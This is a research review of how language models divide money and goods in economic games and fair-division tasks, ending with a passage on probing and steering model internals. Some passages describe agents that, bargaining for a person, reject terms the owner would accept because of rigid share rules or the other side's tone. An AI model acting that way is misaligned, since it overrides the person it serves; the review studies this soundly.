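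Reasoning had no consistent effect on what models would accept. The lowest acceptable offer was lower for the reasoning model o1 (7 points) than for GPT-4o (10), but higher for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (22) than for DeepSeek-V3 (10). All the models in these comparisons are now old, and only GPT-5 mini is from the GPT-5 generation, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

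### The same model, asked differently

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, ran the dictator game on ten open models. They described it in three ways: the model advised "Player A", who divides the money, or it was addressed directly as a player, or it read a third-person description and took the role of Player A. Their regressions imply these gifts:

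| Model | Adviser | Addressed directly | Plays "Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that gives a low figure as an adviser and a high one as a player isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone who would share their own money might still tell a client to keep theirs. But that can't explain why Mistral Small 3.1 gave 16% when addressed directly and 44% as Player A, since it was dividing its own money both times.

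According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people think a model that divides money for someone should be neither stingy nor too generous, and they don't object if it refuses unfair offers.

Wording also affects how models split a sum. Einwiller and colleagues asked eight models to divide a sum, using ten neutral versions of the request and many different system prompts, amounts and units. Half was the most typical answer, and DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely moved from it. Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the sum, while Qwen2.5 7B was more inclined to keep it. Gemini was far more generous when the unit was written as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". Longer system prompts copied from commercial chatbots sometimes made several models more generous.

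The effect of a persona depends on what it describes. Cook and colleagues gave models ordinary biographies, such as that of a secretary from Georgia who mentors younger colleagues, and found a limited effect. Ma (2024), in *A Behavioral Evaluation of LLM Agents in Dictator Games*, had already found that a human identity alone doesn't make a model give as people do. The personas in the Heidelberg experiment described selfishness itself and had a large effect.

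Raising the stakes had no meaningful effect in Cook and colleagues' dictator game. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, Gemma 3 offered a larger one and GPT-5 mini didn't change. When the DeepSeek model played for itself, it offered another AI about 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000, while it offered a human half at every stake. The models were responding to amounts stated in a prompt, and no money changed hands.

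The effect of language is mostly unknown. Li and Shirado tested only in English and caution that culture and training data could change the results.

### Can two numbers describe a model?

If models had stable preferences about inequality, researchers could measure α and β once and use them to predict behaviour in other settings. An early attempt to measure them, *LLM economicus?* (2024), found that models were more averse than people to being ahead and less averse to being behind.

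Cook and colleagues fitted the formula to their dictator games. They assumed that a model chooses each possible gift with a probability proportional to

e^(U/λ)

where λ measures how random its choices are. For Mistral 7B v0.3, the fit gives β = 1.81, α = 1.66 and λ = 0.34. (The paper prints logarithms and swaps the two Greek letters.) The human averages they cite are about 0.42 and 0.49, so they conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

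I would not trust the size of these estimates. In a dictator game, the predicted choices depend only on how steeply utility rises as the gift approaches half and how steeply it falls beyond half. Those slopes are (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, and two slopes can't determine three unknowns. For Mistral, β = 0.89, α = 0.14 and λ = 0.10 predict the same gifts as the published estimates. The data do support the weaker conclusion that a model's β is above 0.5 if half is its most likely gift.

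Another estimate conflicts with the model's behaviour. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports α = 0.454 and β = 0.542 for Gemma in the ultimatum game, but it also reports that Gemma accepted any positive offer. Under the standard formula, a player with that α would refuse any offer below about 24% of the money.

Li and Shirado also had the same models play a game with punishment, which allows a further check. A model gave its partner 50 points, which doubled, and the partner gave nothing back. The model then had 50 points and the partner 200. The model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, which would narrow the gap from 150 to 126. That is worth doing only if 24α is more than 6, which means α is above 0.25.

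GPT-4o's lowest acceptable offer of 10 implies an α of 0.125, and it punished in only 13 of 100 trials, as the formula predicts. Gemini 2.0 Flash would accept 9, which implies an even lower α, but it punished every time. DeepSeek-V3 would accept 10, like GPT-4o, but punished in 90 trials. These two models may have punished the partner for failing to return a favour, which the formula leaves out because it uses only the final amounts. If so, a single α does not describe them correctly.

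*Outraged AI* (2025) also found that four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punished unfair splits more often than people did and gave less weight to the cost of punishing. Their punishment jumped as soon as a 15/15 split became 16/14, then stayed about the same up to 20/10, which doesn't look like a gradual dislike of inequality. People punished more as the split became more unequal.

### Why half?

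In *Prompting Fairness* (Henry, 2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo split $100 evenly in 56 of 70 rounds. There are at least three possible explanations: the model may have a stable preference for equality, it may reproduce the results of a famous experiment from its training data, or it may choose half by default when the prompt gives no reason to do otherwise.

Some models clearly draw on the literature. Phi 4 justified giving 40% in the dictator game by noting that offers of 40% to 50% are commonly accepted, which is a fact about the ultimatum game and irrelevant to a dictator. DeepSeek-R1's gifts averaged 28% and varied little. That is odd for one player but is what a model would do if it reproduced the human average, though it could be a coincidence. Araujo and Uhlig think copying plays little or no role in their results, but they infer this from the models' explanations, which they warn are not a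 reliable guide to how a model reached its answer.

Recall of a particular experiment probably doesn't fully explain why models typically choose half. Einwiller and colleagues also tested sums with up to 20 decimal places, as well as litres of water and kilograms of rice, and half remained the typical answer. However, their example prompt called the other person "a participant", which suggests an experiment.

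Cook and colleagues used a stronger disguise, presenting the decision as a currency exchange, and the models shifted toward self-interest. A stable preference about who ends up with what should survive that change, so the result is evidence against one. It doesn't separate recall of the famous game from a default, because the disguise hides both the game and that someone is waiting for a share. An unfamiliar story that is still openly about sharing would separate them better.

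The control game helps test whether models answer "half" by default. One player cuts the pot in two and the other picks a part, so even a selfish player should cut it evenly. Gemma 3 cut it about evenly but gave nothing in the dictator game, so it wasn't answering "half" to every question about division. OLMo 2 chose about half in both games, which fits a preference for equality and a default answer of "half" equally well.

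Changing what a gift is worth would tell those two apart. Suppose the dictator has 100 and the other player starts with nothing:

| Each unit given becomes | Gift that makes both equal | Result of giving half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 (50 each) | 50 and 50 |
| 3 | 25 (75 each) | 50 and 150 |
| 1/3 | 75 (25 each) | 50 and 17 |

A model with a strong enough aversion to inequality would change its gift in each row, while one with a habit of halving would always give 50. The last row requires the strongest aversion, since a dictator who follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives 75 only if β is above 0.75. Li and Shirado, Einwiller and colleagues, and Cook and colleagues all used dictator games in which the recipient got one unit for each unit given, so the two explanations predict the same gift.

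I think a default is the best of the three explanations for many of the tested models. Half is a sensible answer when the prompt describes two interchangeable people and money that neither has earned. Adding details often changes the answer. In Henry's experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo always gave half as the dictator until the prompts introduced personas and recipients' circumstances. It then gave a millionaire less than half in 14 of 20 rounds. This evidence isn't decisive, because a person who cares about equality might also give less to someone who already has more. Answers that change with wording unrelated to anyone's needs, such as "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", are harder to reconcile with a preference.

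Two studies from October 2026 tested more directly whether models' preferences are stable. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a standard test of how much weight someone gives another person's payoff. The models' scores changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. They also depended on whether a model chose for itself or predicted what others would prefer.

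Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared 15 such tests with three group games, including one with a shared resource. They estimated models' preferences together with tendencies such as short-term planning and random errors. Preferences measured in the standard tests didn't consistently predict what models did in the group games, but the preferences and tendencies estimated from one group game helped predict choices in the others. Models' choices are therefore not arbitrary, but an agent's behaviour in another group game is a better guide to how it will manage a shared resource than its answers to a standard preference test.

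## Which allocations do models judge fair, and do people agree?

Standards of fairness that all recommend an even split of money can conflict when people value goods differently, as with the painting, the clock and the desk. Some researchers ask a model to divide such goods among other people, while others give the model a share and ask whether that share is acceptable.

### Dividing goods among other people

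Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used ten problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in a 2007 questionnaire. Each problem has three to six indivisible goods, and three of the problems also include some money. The models had to find the fairest allocation and could leave goods unallocated. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

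One of the problems with money has three goods, three people and $5. The people and goods have no names in the original, so call them Ada, Ben and Cara, and a lamp, a rug and a chair. A point is worth a dollar to everyone:

| | Lamp | Rug | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cara | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ada gets the lamp, Ben the rug and Cara the chair, they value their items at 45, 40 and 45. Giving the $5 to Ben brings all three to 45, but Cara then envies Ada, because Cara values the lamp at 50. Giving the $5 to Cara ends her envy but leaves Ben at 40. The total value is largest when Cara gets both the lamp and the chair, which leaves Ada with $5 at most.

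Of the people who answered, 55.1% chose the equal division and 12.7% chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal division 8% of the time and Gemini 2%, while Claude and Llama never did. Among the models, only Gemini chose the envy-free division, in 4% of its answers.

The problems without money gave similar results. In one of them, the most common human answer (32.6%) was the only allocation that makes everybody exactly equal. GPT-4o produced it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Hosseini and Khanna then rewrote two problems to make every alternative to the equal division far more unequal, but the models still ignored that division.

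Llama most often chose a division with the largest possible total value. Claude was the only model whose answers were envy-free more often than people's (51.1% versus 43.8%). In two problems, all the models, like people, withheld a good that nobody valued much, because giving it to someone would have caused envy.

People's answers also didn't change significantly when the person dividing the goods was one of the recipients. The models did change their answers, favouring themselves in some cases and giving up value to benefit someone else in others.

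Herreiner and Puppe put all ten problems in one questionnaire, so a person could settle on a principle early and reuse it. The models saw each problem alone, which weakens the comparison with people.

### Choosing from a list

For five problems, Hosseini and Khanna also gave the models a list of four or five allocations and asked them to pick one. Most of the lists came from the allocations people had proposed most often. The results reversed for two of the models. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal allocation more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it. In every problem, Gemini most often picked the allocation with the largest total.

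The obvious explanation is that when the equal allocation is on a list, a model only has to compare a few candidates instead of searching for it. With three people and six goods, any of which may be left out, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible allocations, and perhaps only one makes everybody equal. The models' explanations describe a much simpler procedure than searching through these, in which they hand out the goods one at a time to people who value them highly. This often produces a large total and sometimes avoids envy, but it reaches equality only by chance.

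The failure of GPT-4o and Claude to produce equal divisions is therefore weak evidence that they preferred something else. Another of Hosseini and Khanna's experiments supports this reading. When the prompt told the models that they cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced an allocation that did so about 17% of the time, and the other models did worse. The models had been given the goal, so they probably failed because they couldn't find an allocation that met it.

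Lack of ability is a less convincing explanation for Gemini and Llama, which did not choose the equal allocation even when it was listed as an option. They may have applied a different standard of fairness, but they could also have misjudged the options, since models in this study made errors when comparing values.

Giving models a list of allocations spares them the search, but it might also affect which one they choose. An allocation worth 45 to everyone stands out beside one worth 45, 40 and 50, so a model might pick it without being averse to inequality in general. Hosseini and Khanna therefore tried a second list with larger gaps between people. GPT-4o and Claude still mostly minimised inequality, but Gemini and Llama often chose options with large gaps.

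In the problem where about a third of people proposed the equal division, GPT-4o and Claude both picked it from the list more than 80% of the time. This doesn't show that the models favor equality more than people do, because the people had to devise their own answers and might also have picked it more often from a list. The models' picks were also easy to influence. When the prompt gave the share of people who had proposed each option, every model's most frequent choice changed significantly.

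A user who wants an equal division is better off generating the options with a short program than asking a model like these to invent one. The program can list every allocation of six goods and discard the bad ones, leaving the model or the user to choose among the rest.

### A share of the treasure

Han and colleagues have each model play one of four pirates who have found ten items of treasure. The prompt states what each item is worth to that pirate and which items the pirate has received, and the model says whether it accepts this share.

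The situations and the human answers come from *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), in which Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues asked 150 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge ten divisions each. Han and colleagues gave every model the same sequences of questions, which produced about 1,500 answers per model, each paired with a person's answer.

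In one of the printed prompts, the shares look like this to the pirate who must judge them:

| Who gets it | Items and their worth to the judging pirate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The judging pirate | jacket 12, rum barrel 46 | 58 |
| Pirate 1 | treasure map 15, stone bust 2 | 17 |
| Pirate 2 | silver brick 48, trophy 13, radio 12 | 73 |
| Pirate 3 | basketball 26, diamond 40, necklace 27 | 93 |

The pirate's share, worth 58, is unfair by two standards. It falls just short of the proportional share of 60.25, which is a quarter of the 241 that all ten items are worth together, and the pirate envies Pirates 2 and 3.

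The allocation does pass the weaker tests, however. One is envy-freeness up to one good, which allows envy if removing a single item from the other share would end it. Pirate 3's share is worth 53 without the diamond, and Pirate 2's is worth 25 without the silver brick, both less than 58.

Another test is whether the share is worth at least the pirate's maximin share, which is the worst pile in the best four-way sorting it could make:

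- diamond and basketball, 66
- silver brick and jacket, 60
- rum barrel and radio, 58
- necklace, treasure map, trophy and stone bust, 57

No other sorting has a worst pile above 57, so the pirate's maximin share is 57, and 58 meets it. The 58 also satisfies proportionality up to one good, which requires that adding one item from elsewhere would bring the share up to a quarter of the total, as almost any item would here.

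It isn't obvious what a reasonable pirate should say, because the share is only about two points short of a quarter but somebody else gets 93.

Hosseini, Kavner and the rest of their team divided the people among five versions of the task, with 30 in each:

| Version | Shares the pirate sees | Values the pirate sees | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own | Its own | Is your share acceptable? |
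| 2 | Everyone's | Its own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Everyone's | Its own | Keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | Everyone's | Its own and some of the others' | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Everyone's | Its own and some of the others' | Keep your share or swap? |

In versions 4 and 5, the pirate learns how much the other pirates value their own shares and how much they would value its share. In the versions with a swap, both research teams count keeping the share as judging it fair.

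### How often do the answers match?

Across all versions, the seven models in Han and colleagues' main comparison gave the same answer as the paired person 55% to 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, matched most often, at 67.4%. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, matched 60.9% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 55.1%. Larger models and models that reason more did not match people's answers more often.

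A perfect score was impossible because people disagreed with each other. If three of four people accept a share, a model that always gives the same answer about it can match at most 75% of them. People accepted about 56% of the divisions in the five main categories, so a program that accepted every division would match them about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did. Models and people agreed most about very large and very small shares, where people also agreed most with each other.

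The acceptance rates show where the differences lie:

| Property of the division | People | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 97% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Proportional | 66% | 64% | 58% | 48% | 47% |
| Meets the maximin share | 46% | 19% | 42% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Proportional up to one good | 48% | 21% | 42% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
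| Envy-free up to one good | 39% | 22% | 34% | 5% | 4% |

(In the last three rows, the judging pirate's share fails the stricter test of the same kind. In the maximin-share row it is below a quarter of the total.)

People and models ranked the properties in roughly the same order. But people gave mixed answers about the weaker ones, while the strongest models nearly always refused. About half of people would accept a share like the 58 in the example, but GPT-5.6-Terra would almost certainly turn it down.

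GPT-5.6-Terra behaved as if it were applying a rule to accept any share worth at least a quarter of the total and reject the rest. When it saw only its own share, it accepted 33% of the divisions in three equally sized categories, which is the rate this rule would produce because only one of the categories was proportional. When it could also see everyone else's items, its rate fell to 19%, presumably because it could now see better shares. People's rate rose from 80% to 86% with the same change.

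### "Acceptable" and "would you swap?"

How much stricter the stronger models are than people depends on the question. Averaged over all the divisions where every share was visible, people called 73% acceptable and GPT-5.6-Terra called 30% acceptable, a gap of 43 points. When offered a swap, people chose to keep 31% of the divisions and GPT-5.6-Terra chose to keep 26%, a gap of 5 points.

People seem to distinguish a share that is good enough from one they wouldn't exchange for anything on offer, while GPT-5.6-Terra seems to treat the two questions as almost the same. The model is much less willing than people to call a share acceptable when a better one exists, but if this reading is right, it would be misleading to say that it has a higher standard of fairness in general.

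Other models reacted differently. Phi-4's acceptance fell sharply when it was offered a swap, as people's did, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25% to 46%. Models also approved fewer divisions when the question said "fair" instead of "acceptable", or when it asked about the whole allocation instead of the pirate's share. These smaller changes in wording had less effect on the models with the most advanced reasoning.

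To see what the models were checking, Han and colleagues had another model label the written reasoning of three of them. When the pirate saw only its own share, the reasoning was usually about whether the share was worth a quarter of the total. When a division involved envy and the question included the option to swap, most of the reasoning concerned only the pirate's own gain. A second model's labels mostly matched the first's. The written reasoning fits the acceptance rates, though it may not be what determined the answers.

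The swaps in version 5 test whether a pirate will give something up for another pirate. When a swap would have benefited both pirates, people made it 47.5% of the time and most of the models made it 85% of the time. When it would have helped the other pirate but left the chooser worse off, people made it 17% of the time, Gemma 3 27B about 2%, and the other six models never.

Han and colleagues relate the human rate of 17.07% to concern for others. They may be right, but the evidence is thin, because that rate could come from as few as seven swaps out of 41. Some of those swaps could also be mistakes. The same people passed up more than half of the swaps that would have helped both sides, which suggests that some weren't checking the numbers carefully. People also took swaps that helped them and hurt another pirate 72% of the time, and Hosseini and colleagues conclude that selfishness was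 the main reason for swapping. GPT-5.6-Terra took such swaps 99.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 35%.

Han and colleagues warn that a strict agent bargaining for someone may hold out for an exactly fair division, which often doesn't exist, and reject terms its owner would have been happy with. Lei's car sellers had the opposite problem of agreeing too readily.

### Why did training on human answers not help?

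Han and colleagues tried to close the gap by fine-tuning Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B (training the finished models further) on 1,190 of the human answers. They tested the models on the other 310 answers, which were about different divisions.

When every share was visible, Phi-4 matched people more often on whether a share was acceptable, because it answered yes every time, however good or bad the division was. It didn't improve on the swap questions, and Gemma's accuracy on those fell by more than 40%.

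Han and colleagues blame the small amount of data. That is plausible for Gemma, whose answers got worse. Another possible reason for Phi-4's result is that each training example pairs a division with one person's answer, without indicating why that person accepted when somebody else refused. Without that information, the best guess about any one person is the majority answer. People called 73% of these shares acceptable, so always answering yes is a good way to match them.

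The test would also miss a model that had learned how opinion was divided, because Han and colleagues generally had the open models print only their single most probable answer. A model that had learned that 90% of people accept one division and 60% accept another would print yes for both. Its answers would look like mere imitation even though its probabilities reflected the spread of opinion. Comparing those probabilities with the shares of people who accepted each division would show whether Phi-4 learned anything, but about four people answered each question on average, too few to measure the shares well.

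More data of the same kind might therefore improve the probabilities without changing the printed answers. An agent that represents one person needs to know what that person would accept, and the average opinion of 150 strangers is a poor substitute.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

People favoured equality when they divided goods for others, while the people who played pirates approved most often of envy-free divisions. These results are compatible. In the first three versions of the pirate task, players couldn't tell what the other shares were worth to their owners, so they couldn't judge whether the division was equal. Han and colleagues also didn't test for equality. Many people in both studies accepted envy. Most gave Ben the $5, which left Cara envying Ada, and the pirate players accepted 39% of the divisions that were envy-free only up to one good.

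The findings on models are harder to reconcile, because even as planners, models favour different things in different studies. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and 15 goods. They told the models to allocate the goods fairly and reply with only the allocation.

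Their main measure is how close an allocation comes to being envy-free up to one good. The score is the largest number α, up to 1, for which every person i and every other person j satisfy

value to i of i's share ≥ α × value to i of j's share without one good

where the good left out is the one that helps most. If Ada's share is worth 30 to her and Ben's is worth 100, or 60 without his best item, α is at most 0.5.

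| | Envy score | Total value, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Program that maximises the Nash product | 100% | 86% |

The program's allocations left no envy beyond one good, but their total value was 6 to 8 points lower than that of the models' allocations. Even when asked to be fair, the models chose the higher total value and left some people with very little. They came closer to the envy standard on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods.

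Hosseini and Khanna found that models often avoided envy, while Cookson and colleagues found that some of the same models neglected even a weak version of that standard. Both results could occur if a model gives each good to whoever values it most. With three people and three goods, each person often gets a favourite item and envies nobody. But with 15 goods, if some people value everything more highly than the others do, those people get nearly everything. Cookson and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the models did much better on envy when there were only as many goods as people, and in those cases they tended to give everyone the same number of items.

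The habit is also easiest for a model that has to answer without working anything out. Cookson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why Claude and Gemini reached higher totals when the prompt grouped the values by good, which puts the competing numbers side by side.

Ability doesn't fully explain the results, though. When Cookson and colleagues defined the envy standard in the prompt and asked for an allocation that met it, the models improved but still did worse as the conflict between that standard and total value grew. The researchers then presented the same task as a mathematical puzzle that didn't mention fairness or allocating goods. Claude still favoured the higher total, but GPT-4o and Gemini no longer got worse as the conflict grew, so part of their earlier shortfall came from how they interpreted the request. The word "fair" seems to suggest other ideas, such as doing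 the most good overall.

Cookson and colleagues advise users who want a particular standard to state it as a mathematical objective, without mentioning fairness. That is good advice for them, but people who ask for a fair division usually haven't chosen a standard, so the model will in effect choose one for them.

The studies don't support attributing one principle of fairness to a model. GPT-4o favoured a large total when it produced a division from scratch and equality when it picked from a list. Newer models in the pirate's position checked whether they had a quarter of the total or whether anyone else had a better share. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a judge and a claimant have different roles. But GPT-4o was an outside planner both times, and only the format of the task changed. Han and colleagues tested neither GPT-4o nor any Claude model, so it is unclear whether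 the two models that picked equality would be strict in the pirate's position. A more direct test would have one current model divide a set of goods, choose between divisions of the same goods, and judge a share of them as a recipient.

### How the decision is delivered

People also care about how others treat them when a decision is made. Organisational psychologists call this interactional fairness and divide it into respectful treatment and adequate explanation. Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether respect and explanation both affect what a model will accept.

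Binkyte had one GPT-4 agent propose how to split ten tokens and another accept or refuse. The proposer asked for five, six or seven tokens for itself, was either respectful or dismissive, and either gave a clear reason or didn't. The project was either collaborative or competitive. Binkyte ran each of the 24 combinations five times.

The split affected decisions most. The responder almost always refused 7–3, and it accepted 6–4 mainly when the proposer was both polite and clear. In the collaborative setting, it usually accepted an even split regardless of the proposer's wording, but it sometimes refused one solely because of how the proposer made the offer. In one competitive run, the proposer announced five tokens each and added "End of discussion." The responder refused, citing the tone and the missing justification. Inequality aversion can't explain this refusal, because the split was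 equal.

However, the prompts explain much of this. They instructed the responder to assess the tone and the justification and then decide based on perceived fairness, so a model that follows instructions would consider both. The prompts may also explain Binkyte's finding that explanations mattered more in the competitive setting and respect mattered more in the collaborative one, since the competitive prompt included the requirement that each side's gain "has to be properly justified".

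The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 can tell a rude offer from a polite one and act on the difference when told to look for it. Testing whether politeness affects a model's decisions by default would require giving the responder only the offer and the message. If it does, an agent could reject a good deal because the other side was curt, or accept a poor one because the other side was charming. TERMS-Bench gives some reason to expect this, since models captured less surplus when the opponent's wording was friendly or pushy than when it was muted.

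### Need and merit

The people in all these problems differ only in what they value. None of them is poorer than the others or worked harder for the goods. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out need, merit and past disadvantage, which people often argue about when they divide an inheritance or a relief budget.

Two people can give an item the same number of points for different reasons. A coat could be worth 40 points to Ada because she is cold and 40 to Ben because he likes the colour. Every rule discussed here treats the two claims alike. But in a 1984 study by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, which Hosseini and colleagues describe, the division people preferred depended on whether the values reflected needs, tastes or beliefs.

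Cookson and colleagues replaced people and objects with siblings dividing heirlooms or teams dividing machines, and the models' allocations hardly changed. Han and colleagues turned the pirates into refugees sharing a box of disaster relief. Most results stayed similar, but two models' answers changed a lot when they saw only their own share. Phi-4 accepted every proportional share as a pirate but 27% of them as a refugee. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from accepting 7% of the shares that met only the maximin share to accepting 43%. Changing the story this way doesn't test how a model weighs need, because all four refugees were in the same position.

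Describing the model's own character also had some effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every share worth at least half of the total when the prompt didn't describe its character, but only 37% of them when the prompt called it a generous person. It apparently judged the rest too large, a judgement that the standard pirate task rarely elicits.

A proper test would keep all the values fixed and change one person's claim. One refugee might have two children to look after, or one pirate might have dug up the treasure alone. A model that still refused less than a quarter for itself would be applying a rule about shares. Accepting less from a needier or harder-working party would show that it was responding to need or effort, which these experiments leave out. The closest result so far comes from the money games, where GPT-3.5 Turbo usually gave a millionaire less than half.

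## Can fairness be found inside the model?

When a model splits money evenly in an ordinary dictator game, the split doesn't show whether the model prefers equality or just answers "half" by default. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for more evidence in the numbers it computes as it produces an answer. If the model represents fairness and uses that representation to divide things, they should be able to find the representation and change the model's decisions by altering it.

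### Activations, directions and features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, revises that list in a series of layers, and uses the final list to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model used in much of this research, has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token in each. Researchers often look only at the activations for the last token of the prompt, because these can reflect everything before it.

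A single activation usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of activations. The simplest method takes the average activations on texts that have some property and subtracts the average on texts that don't:

v = average h with the property − average h without it

Here h is the list of activations. Suppose a model had only two, and they averaged (3, 1) on fair divisions and (1, 1) on unfair ones. Then v is (2, 0). A new text's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry in v. The average fair text scores 6 and the average unfair one 2, so a new text that scores above 4 is closer to the fair ones.

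A probe is a classifier trained on activations. A linear probe calculates

score = w · h + b

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the score is positive for one kind of text and negative for the other.

Both methods need someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features:

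h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f measures how active that feature is. The sum may include hundreds of thousands of features, but training keeps all but a few at zero for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it or from the tokens it makes more likely.

To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy selected values from one run into the other. Suppose a model gives away $50 under one prompt and $20 under another. If copying a feature's value from the first run into the second raises the gift to $40, that feature can account for two thirds of the difference.

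Steering doesn't need a matching run. It adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model works:

h′ = h + αv

The sign of α determines which way the vector pushes the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how to build such a vector, using a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. The model processes the question once with each answer filled in, and the difference between the two sets of activations shows how it represents the choice. As the title suggests, vectors made this way don't always work.

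### Four tests for a representation

It is easy to find a direction that separates some fair examples from some unfair ones. A claim that a model represents fairness needs more support than that, and there are four things worth checking:

- Researchers can read the representation out of the activations, and do so better than they could from superficial features of the prompt.
- Changing it changes what the model does.
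- Changing it leaves unrelated behaviour alone.
- It works in situations other than the ones researchers used to find it.

The comparison with superficial features matters because probes are normally accurate. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, points out that a model that produces two different outcomes must distinguish between them somewhere inside. Its best probe scored 0.97, but simple facts about the prompts already gave 0.80, so the probe added 17 points. Similarly, if every example of a fair division contains the number 50, a probe may be detecting only that number.

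A model may represent something without that representation affecting its choices. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a direction inside a model that tracks whether a gain or loss has been realised or exists only on paper. At first, an increase of one standard deviation along this direction seemed to predict that the model would bet an extra 84 Swiss francs. Once the researchers accounted for differences between the prompts, the predicted increase fell to 5 francs, which could easily be chance.

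The opposite mistake is to conclude that a direction represents fairness because adding it changes how much a model gives. Many other directions can have the same effect. In *Social Priors* (2026), adding directions for emotions to Qwen3-32B changed how much it transferred to another player, and adding them more strongly had a larger effect.

### Early fairness dimensions

The first attempts used embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as a single list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness*, Izzidien and Stillwell (2021) wanted to score how fair the act in a sentence is. They expected the obvious method, subtracting the embedding of "it was unfair" from that of "it was fair", to work badly because people use the word "fair" in many ways.

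They turned to psychology instead, including research on the dictator game, and concluded that people's judgements of fairness depend mainly on responsibility, along with benefit, emotion and consequences. They wrote a pair of opposite sentences for each factor:

| Factor | Fair end | Unfair end |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | it was very responsible | it was very irresponsible |
| Emotion | it was joyous | it was sad |
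| Public benefit | it was beneficial to society | it was not beneficial to society |
| Personal benefit | it was beneficial | it was harmful |
| Consequence | was free to and rewarded | was sent to prison and punished |

Subtracting the second sentence from the first in each row and adding the five results gives their fairness vector. It classified 155 of 190 test sentences correctly, compared with 117 for the vector made from "fair" and "unfair". (The paper describes 200 sentences, but its table of results adds up to 190.)

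Much of this success is due to the test sentences, which include "the shopkeeper assisted the customer", "the boy hit the baby" and "the prisoner murdered the inmate". Sorting these requires telling kind acts from cruel ones, not judging how something was divided, and a vector that contains "beneficial" and "harmful" suits that task. The vector's scores also correlated at 0.66 with those of a program that measures how positive a text sounds.

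Izzidien and Stillwell reply that the vector captures more than tone, and some of their examples support this. The vector scored "the jury convicted the innocent" as unfair, while the other program rated the sentence positive, presumably because of the word "innocent". But a sentence about a judge who rightly jails a thief might also score as unfair, since prison and punishment are at the unfair end of the scale.

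In *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, Fitz (2023) applied the same five pairs to embeddings based on GPT-3.5, which have 1,536 numbers each. He scored sentences from the 2021 study on the fairness dimension and divided the range of scores into overlapping intervals. He then grouped similar sentences within each interval and linked groups that shared sentences. The resulting network had one region of fair sentences and one of unfair sentences. Fitz concluded that GPT models develop a moral dimension and an understanding of fairness during training.

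That conclusion goes well beyond the result. The method used the fairness scores to determine which sentences could be in the same group, so it keeps high and low scores apart by design. The sentences also mostly describe plainly good or bad acts, which almost any positive-to-negative scale would separate. Both studies only read information from embeddings and changed nothing, so they don't show whether a model uses this information when it makes a decision.

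### Bias against groups is a different concept

Some research on "fairness" inside language models is about social bias. In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect when a model is about to give a stereotyped answer. In one of their questions, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old had a meeting, and the model has to say who forgot about it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, and blaming the older person counts as biased.

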